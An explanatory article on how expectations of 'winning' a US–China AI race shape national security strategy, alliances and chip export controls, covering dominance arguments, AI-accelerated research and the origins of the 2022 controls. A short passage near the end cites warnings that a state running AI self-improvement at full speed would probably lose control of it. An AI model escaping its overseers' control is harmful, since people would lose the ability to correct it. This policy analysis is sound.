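# How beliefs about winning an AI race shape national security strategy and alliance relations

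## What an "AI race" is and what winning it would mean

An "AI race" is a competition between states for a lead in artificial intelligence (AI), which they expect to bring large economic, military or political gains. In the United States, that expectation is official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which recommends actions for federal agencies, begins with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Three of President Donald Trump's advisers, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser, signed the introduction, which compares the contest to the space race. American officials usually have China in mind as the rival.

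An AI race has no end point as obvious as the 1969 Moon landing was for the space race, and the advisers' text supports several. In their second sentence, the prize goes to "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem". Two pages later, the aim is to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead the world in applying them. A country could reach one of these goals without reaching the others.

### The technology in brief

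Much of the rivalry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips until the models perform well. The computing power this takes is called compute. Running a finished model for its users also takes compute, so a country's stock of chips limits both how capable a model its companies can train and how many people, firms or military units can use it.

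Only a few firms design and make the best chips, so governments can try to slow a rival by withholding them. They do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving a technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It and several allies also restrict sales of the machines that make such chips.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Such wide disagreement makes AGI an awkward finish line, because two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was AGI.

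### Three meanings of winning

In the most ambitious sense, winning means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. People who expect such a lead usually reason that advanced AI would speed up its own improvement until nobody else could catch up. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits this meaning, although it doesn't specify what the winner would gain.

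A contest for a decisive advantage has a finish line, and the outcome depends on who reaches it first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat a clearly defined goal as part of what makes something a race, and observe that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They add that losing would be far less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage. The bar for such an advantage is high, since according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity.

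A decisive advantage is by definition a lasting one, and sceptics doubt that any lead in AI would last. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) accepts that large technological advantages have tended to come before hegemony, as in Britain's case, but notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A state on its way to a decisive advantage might want its allies' chips, money or scientists, but it would have little military need of allies once it could impose its will on every rival.

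Another kind of lead is an ecosystem lead, in which more of the world uses one country's chips, models and technical standards than its rivals'. Suppose a bank in Jakarta builds its services on American models running on American chips. Its engineers learn those tools, its software depends on them, and switching to a Chinese supplier becomes expensive. When thousands of companies and ministries make similar choices, the supplying country earns revenue and gains a large say over standards. The White House wants to export the full range of American AI technology, from hardware to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and warns that countries unable to buy it will turn to America's rivals.

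Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls it a platform race, an "infinite game" with no finish line in which the outcome depends on how widely a country's technology spreads. Switching costs can protect a leader for years, but a cheaper competitor can win the next round of customers even if the leader has the best model. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, reports more than 700 million downloads of the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Allies are indispensable in a platform race because they are a large part of the market, and a country that drove them away would shrink its own ecosystem.

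The last meaning is an adoption lead, which means being ahead in using AI in the armed forces and the economy, regardless of who built the best model. Ukraine is the clearest example. It has no frontier developer, but CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* describes it as the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI, with drones that navigate and strike despite Russian jamming. These systems have raised strike success rates from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

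Large organisations find it hard to adopt AI. The White House believes that slow adoption, not a shortage of models or tools, is holding back the benefits of AI, and it wants regular comparisons of how far the American and rival security establishments have adopted it. According to Graylin, the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive national security work, and press reports suggested that it used a model about 20 months old to plan operations against Iran in 2026. If those reports are right, the people planning the war were not yet benefiting from much of the American lead in models.

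An adoption lead has no finish line either, because each side's relative position changes as both learn. The lead could outlast any single model, since training, doctrine and working habits are slow to copy. But it is also open to countries that will never build a frontier model, and a state can pursue it largely at home. Allies play a more limited role, though forces that fight together need systems that work together, and a country without its own models needs a supplier it can trust. China's leaders may care more about this contest than about AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to reach AGI.

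*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay from July 2025, divides the subject more finely, into five races between the United States and China. It treats military and economic adoption as separate races and a "race to the bottom" as the fifth. These distinctions matter for policy because officials can shift from one meaning to another without noticing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage in chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation and so secure lasting superiority. Strengths like these support an ecosystem lead, which a country has to keep earning, but people who hold this belief expect them to be as permanent as a decisive advantage.

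### Where the contest stands in late 2026

American companies lead in frontier models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. These three mostly keep their best models closed, which means customers can use them over the internet but cannot download them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese. On a widely used index of overall ability, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

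Open-weight models are months behind closed models, though how many months depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because some Chinese companies, including ByteDance, keep leading products closed.

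Observers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. Graylin wrote in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls. Neither gap comes close to a decisive strategic advantage on its own. To become one, a lead of a few months would have to grow very quickly or produce a military breakthrough while it lasted.

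The American lead in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, estimated from these how much power the computers could draw, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated that the site's capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a common unit. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth.

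Cottier and Bye think two other sites in China probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Figures for whole countries are more mixed. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15%. But in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted data centres of every kind by power capacity and found 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one.

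Much of the difference lies in the chips. Huawei's main AI chip has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have about two and a half times the H100's performance. Huawei also makes fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply performance by the number of chips and expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. They name export controls as the main constraint on Huawei's growth. China has an advantage in electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

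### From expectation to alliance policy

Leaders' expectations of AI affect other countries in several steps. Leaders form a view of what winning the race would bring, and officials turn that view into strategy through budgets, export rules and military plans. The strategy then changes how the state treats other countries, including which may buy its chips, which it promises to defend and which it tries to hold back. Their responses may strengthen the original belief, as when a rival speeds up its own AI programme. Any of these steps can fail; for example, a president may talk of dominance while government departments go on negotiating with allies much as before.

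In the study of alliances, abandonment is an ally's fear that its partner will leave it undefended. French president Charles de Gaulle voiced this fear in 1961 when he questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris in a nuclear war. Entrapment is the opposite fear, that the partner will drag the ally into its own conflicts. British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950 because President Harry Truman had publicly raised the possibility of using the atomic bomb in Korea, and the British government feared a wider war.

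Hedging means keeping an alliance while building alternatives in case it fails, as France did when it developed its own nuclear weapons and stayed in NATO. Burden-shifting means that the stronger partner hands its allies the main responsibility for defending their own regions. President Richard Nixon moved in that direction in 1969, when he told Asian allies that they should supply most of the manpower for their own defence.

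Governments are already hedging in AI. Many now speak of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and run the AI it needs without another state's permission. According to Segal, the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by building strength in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres. Segal is unsure they can, because they may never catch up if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

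## The argument that an AI lead could become lasting dominance

Some people expect the country that leads in AI to permanently dominate all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up, so a country that is a few months ahead when this happens will pull further ahead. It would then use its better AI to gain military or economic superiority, perhaps even over states with nuclear weapons, and finally stop anyone else from catching up.

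A state with that kind of superiority would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). Ordinary military strength falls far short of it. The United States has spent more on its military than any other country for decades, yet it cannot dictate terms to Russia, which could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

Each step depends on the one before, so small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. For illustration, if someone gives each step a 70% chance of following from the last, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A believer can accept that figure and still think a one-in-four chance of a rival ruling the world justifies almost any effort to prevent it.

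### Three versions and their place for allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length version of the argument, in June 2024. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and, as Lawfare reported, that reaching superintelligence first would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He was also raising money for an investment fund built on this thesis. He thought the US government would inevitably end up running an AGI project and wanted a coalition of democracies around it, which would make allies junior partners in an American programme. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China and other adversaries a deal. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, the US would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept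 safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave allies a larger part in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that "a coalition of democracies" secure its supply chain to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this passage in a critique, *The Hopium Wars*. The coalition would draw in more and more countries by using its military superiority to put pressure on them and offering them a share in AI's benefits. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their lead into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Allies matter in this plan both as suppliers and as members, because each country that joins makes the coalition stronger. The coalition would still have to settle who controls the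 strongest models, since American companies build nearly all of them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in detail how a state could achieve dominance but advise against trying, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that does. They say little about allies and treat the contest as one mainly between great powers that cannot count on help from others. They also want the United States to manufacture advanced AI chips at home, which would make it less dependent on a partner, Taiwan, and protect its supply in a crisis over the island.

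### Can AI speed up AI research?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development that runs with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together could do as much work as a million human researchers. Experiments take time and chips, so progress would not become a million times faster. But they point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

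This was mostly conjecture when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, but by 2026 companies had measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the new code in its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

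Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative. With every new model, the company has Claude make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, its best model averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

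Deciding what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That result is less impressive in light of Anthropic's check on 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice. The models did better in only about 20% of those.

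If research still needs people for some of the work, they limit the speed of the whole, a constraint computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes research as a whole about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the overall speedup to tenfold. Anthropic has already run into such a limit, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Chips and electricity could also limit the pace.

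The advances of 2026 therefore make the first step of the dominance argument much more credible than it was in 2024. AI already speeds up AI research, and it could do so a great deal more without ever working entirely on its own. The figures come from a company that sells the technology, but they include results that weaken the company's case. They do not show who benefits from the faster research. It helps the leader pull away only if the leader can keep rivals from using the same tools, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the United States and China, complains that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research.

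### What happens to a lead of a few months

Suppose AI capability doubles every d months and the rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/d) times the rival's, so the same lead gives a larger relative advantage when progress is faster. This is only an illustration, because nobody can measure AI capability with a single number. The seven-month lead in the table is also an assumption, though it lies within the range of recent estimates.

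| Time for capability to double | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | about 17 million times |

A country seven months ahead has less than twice its rival's capability if capability doubles every nine months, but 128 times as much if it doubles every month, because the lead then amounts to seven doublings. The tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would cut the doubling time from nine months to just under one. For comparison, Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has been doubling about every four months. The 17 million in the corner of the table shows why such curves shouldn't be extended too far, since growth at that rate would run out of chips, power or ideas long before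 two years had passed.

The formula doesn't imply the dominance doctrine's claim that any gap would keep growing once AI research was automated. If both countries improve at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. It grows only while the leader has sped up and the rival has not. Suppose the leader's doubling time drops from nine months to one, and the rival's does the same seven months later. The ratio climbs from 1.7 to 128 during those seven months and then stays there.

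The speedup might also be short. If it lasted three months for each country before a shortage of chips ended it, the ratio would peak at about 11, then fall back to 1.7 once the rival had gone through its own speedup. The leader would have the larger lead for only a few months, which would have lasting value only if it did something irreversible in that time. For the gap to keep growing without limit, each improvement would have to make the next one come even faster, or the leader would have to hold its rival back.

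Rivals also copy the leader. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Joe Biden, calls China a fast follower. In the November 2025 podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he said China was probably six months behind, and that a year or two earlier the gap would have been one or two years. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote with Jim Mitre, attributes China's progress to its own innovation and to the theft of intellectual property. Kahl and Mitre expect being first to matter less as frontier models become easier to obtain.

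One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A spy could go further and steal the model's weights, which are computer files and can be copied like any others. Theft would matter most if AI advanced as quickly as believers in dominance expect. If capability were doubling every month, a theft that cut a seven-month lead to one month would reduce the leader's advantage from 128-fold to twofold.

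Anthropic replies that China keeps up only because the United States fails to stop Chinese companies from smuggling in American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed these routes. It reasons that a country with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same compute. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power, already far below Nvidia's, falls by half relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027.

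This is the best case for a lasting lead, because a country cannot copy chips the way it can copy a model. But it depends on enforcement, which has so far been leaky, and Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's forecasts have also changed. In an old pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In May 2026, it said American models led the best Chinese ones by at least several months, and warned that China could catch up by 2028.

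### From better models to military superiority

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most situations but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. An AI-designed cyberweapon that destroyed a country's power grid and communications might achieve this. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear threat as well, and only this fits the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. To gain it, a state might need sensors that revealed every submarine, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a defence that stopped almost every missile.

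Aschenbrenner expected an AI lead to bring military dominance. He thought militaries without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. In one of his examples, robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

That example also shows why a lead in AI capability doesn't translate directly into a military one. A superintelligent system might design an excellent interceptor in a day, but people would then have to build factories, obtain materials, mass-produce the interceptors and test them against realistic targets. The armed forces would have to install them, connect them to radars and train crews. Design software that was 128 times better would not make these steps 128 times faster. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, build more missiles or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States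 invested heavily in missile defence under the Strategic Defense Initiative, but that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible.

Production is also China's greatest strength. According to Kahl, China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 35,000. Kahl told Chivvis that inventing a new missile is not enough because somebody still has to make it. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might one day remove this constraint, but the country with more factories and robots would have a head start in building them.

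Cyberweapons are the main exception, because software does not have to be manufactured. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy some new AI capabilities in weeks. In the first weeks of a programme to secure important software, the AI model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. A state with sole access to such a model could repair its own systems and attack everyone else's. But victims can repair their systems too. The programme was itself defensive, and people struggled to fix the flaws as quickly as the model found them.

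Secure nuclear forces are the hardest obstacle to lasting dominance. An attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once to escape retaliation. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. Even if the chance for each is 99%, the chance of destroying them all is about 82%, so there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. Submarines and aircraft would lower the attacker's odds further. These numbers are only an illustration. A real attacker would also be unable to rehearse the strike against the other country's actual forces.

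Some people who believe an AI lead could become lasting dominance argue that nuclear deterrence might fail. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever being appropriate. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. His argument is a good reason to protect nuclear forces against AI, but only weak evidence that the leader of an AI race could overcome them.

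Amodei argues that countermeasures such as drones or cyberdefences can match an AI-equipped attacker only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. That is probably right, but the argument then depends on the size of the lead. A country three months behind may have AI good enough to defend itself, unless progress is so fast that three months makes a huge difference in capability.

### Economic superiority and split leadership

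A country could also try to dominate through its economy, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing the best technology would achieve this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studied the industrial revolutions and found that economic leadership went to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, most widely. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had more ordinary engineers who could put machines to use across many industries, and it became the larger industrial power. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the American economy, which used computers more widely.

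If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in frontier models will matter little, because spreading the technology takes decades and depends on skills, training and institutions. Those who expect dominance can object that people had to learn to use earlier technologies, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the installing and teaching itself. They may be right about software, but AI cannot so easily remove the other obstacles. Anthropic concedes that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production, societies or markets. Ding's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a brief lead brings economic supremacy. It is weaker against the possibility of a sudden military breakthrough, which wouldn't need to spread through the whole economy.

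Kahl makes a related objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), arguing that an edge in one area of AI competition does not automatically carry over to the others. The United States leads in frontier models and above all in compute, but China could lead in putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles, and in selling cheaper systems around the world. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity, with two AI superpowers that have different strengths. He thinks the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip makes this outcome more likely.

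Someone who expects superintelligence could argue that it would let a country win all these contests at once, since it would also design better robots and factories. Kahl's forecast assumes no such leap. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI progress will speed up, since Kahl and Anthropic largely agree on the two countries' present strengths.

### Could the winner stay ahead for good?

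To make its position permanent, the winner would have to prevent every other country from building comparable AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, it could do this by force or the threat of force. It would then have to monitor the world's data centres and chip factories for as long as it wanted to stay dominant. Aschenbrenner and Amodei prefer a settlement in which the losers accept limits because they see they cannot win. But a rival that expected such a settlement might act while it still had the power to resist.

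Critics complain that advocates of an AGI race have no way to measure progress towards victory and no theory of victory, meaning an account of how a lead would make the other side give up. Kahl observes that Washington broadly agrees on competing with China but not on the end state it wants. People judge who is ahead mainly by comparing models and compute. A president cannot use these measures to determine whether a seven-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.7 or 128, because that depends on how fast AI will improve next. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) therefore call for a strategy that allows for several possible courses of AI development.

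The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, is enthusiastic about AI but sceptical that it will provide a decisive strategic advantage. An article in Lawfare similarly accepts that superior AI can benefit the United States "on the margin", but objects to treating such benefits as a reason to abandon the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

Some believers have adjusted their position. Anthropic now writes that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it describes the competition as an ongoing contest for advantage. It expects a large American lead to deter aggression, attract partners and give Washington leverage over Beijing, with the lead and the coalition strengthening each other. These benefits are plausible, and they answer the complaint about a missing theory of victory. But they amount to a strong bargaining position, which a country can lose, and that is much less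 than a decisive strategic advantage.

All versions of the argument also assume that the winner controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the main difference between people who expect dominance and people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that ran an intelligence recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it. Tegmark also warns that only machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China.

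Believers reply that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to be careful, whereas closely matched developers feel pressure to skip safety tests. That reply works best when progress is slow. If capability doubled every month, a government that paused for three months to check its systems would forgo an eightfold gain, and a seven-month lead would allow only two such pauses.

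## How that argument shaped US policy up to January 2025

The idea that an AI lead could become permanent began among researchers and technology executives. It reached the US government through a congressional commission, a university think tank and a small group of people who moved from both into the White House. By January 2025, it had helped produce rules on how many AI chips almost every country could buy.

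### The commission and the think tank

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. When the commission published its interim report in November 2019, he promised that the final report would "say how we will win this competition", as TechNode's *US should extend export ban, bump AI spending* (2019) reported. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing to the US government.

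The final report came out in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, told Americans that they "must win the AI competition" with China, which the two men already considered a peer in many areas. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. But their letter never mentions AGI, and the report's executive summary rejects the comparison with the race to the Moon. The commissioners feared that the United States would fall behind in many uses of AI at once, rather than lose a race to a single invention.

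NSCAI also put allies at the centre of its plan. Its foreign policy chapter, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, begins by warning that the United States cannot compete with authoritarian rivals "if it acts alone". It proposes a coalition of like-minded countries to coordinate research, technical standards and export controls.

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) was fairly cautious in its detailed advice on export controls. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse to sell China the machines needed to make advanced chips, to keep China two generations behind. It did not recommend banning sales of the chips themselves, because sweeping controls could badly damage the American chip industry. Companies selling high-end AI chips would only have to certify that buyers would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance.

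Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced much of the research behind the later controls, and several of the people who wrote them came from there. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, launched the centre in January 2019 with a $55 million grant listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CSET later reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the NSCAI and had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed.

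Three researchers at the centre, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. All three had joined the Biden administration by 2021, along with Matheny and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI. McGuire told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that the group had seen "a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". The first Trump administration had already shown that the government had the legal power to use it.

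The chokepoint idea also drew on earlier AI safety work, in which some researchers proposed "compute governance", or controlling AI development by controlling the hardware it needs. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, these researchers originally wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and the focus shifted to China only around 2021 and 2022.

### Companies with something to sell

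Many of the people who warned of a race stood to profit from it. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that one official concluded this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, warned members of Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion.

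Schmidt was also an investor. In December 2022, the Office of Senator Warren (2022) cited reports that companies he had invested in had received Pentagon contracts worth millions of dollars, and said this might have created a conflict of interest with his role on the commission. The privacy group EPIC found that his financial disclosure was 38 pages long, far longer than the other commissioners', and that the government had withheld all of it. None of this proves that Schmidt gave advice he did not believe.

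Critics have made a similar complaint about CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House to work on AI policy. It also notes that the centre's main funder was a major investor in Anthropic, which favoured some of the resulting policies. But the funder's original grant came two years before Anthropic was founded, so it cannot have been meant to protect that investment.

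Commercial interests explain the pressure for more government spending on AI better than they explain the chip controls. Nvidia and America's three largest makers of chipmaking equipment fought the controls. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although Nvidia's sales there grew.

### Farrell's four claims and Webster's interviews

The political scientist Henry Farrell believes that technology executives and security officials came to share a "New Washington Consensus", and that Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape it. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay from 2025 in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he boils it down to four claims:

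- Competition between the United States and China is everything.
- AGI is right around the corner.
- Whoever gets to AGI first is likely to win.
- America's big advantage is its hold over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

The four claims are much more persuasive together than separately. Chip controls cost American companies sales, anger China and give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end the American advantage. These drawbacks outweigh the benefits if AI will develop over several decades, but the controls look much better to someone who expects AGI within a few years, because the United States could win before China's chipmakers caught up. Farrell therefore suspects that the most important belief was that AI would soon improve itself. He counts Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, among the believers, along with Anthropic's Dario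 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

Farrell is a sceptic about AGI, and he based his account on informal conversations. Graham Webster, who studies China at Stanford University, later interviewed former Biden officials for WIRED. In a passage Farrell quotes, Webster reports that key officials thought AI was nearing one or more turning points that could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought that AGI or a self-improving system might be close. They judged the risk that China would get there first "too great to ignore".

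Webster presents this fear as one motive among several and attributes the belief in AGI only to some officials. The interviews took place after ChatGPT had made AGI a common topic in Washington, so the officials may have remembered it as mattering more in 2022 than it did. Still, they helped make the policy, and their account fits the professional backgrounds of the people who designed it.

### The October 2022 controls

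The Biden team inherited the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. The first Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, but companies kept supplying Huawei with goods that never passed through the United States. In 2020, the administration used the rule to close this gap, which allowed it to forbid the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to make chips for Huawei.

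Biden's advisers began work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the presidential transition and later added AI chips. Biden told them to keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition generally. He had approved the plan by early 2022. That August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China fired missiles around the island, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100. Former officials told The Wire China that the Chinese exercises had made the controls more urgent but had not caused them.

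On 16 September, Sullivan said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China, the goal the NSCAI had recommended, was no longer enough and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The Commerce Department published the full controls on 7 October. They covered the supply chain at several points:

- **Chips.** Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on both its computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Officials would normally refuse.
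- **Machines.** Similar restrictions applied to the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not simply replace the imports.
- **People.** Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.
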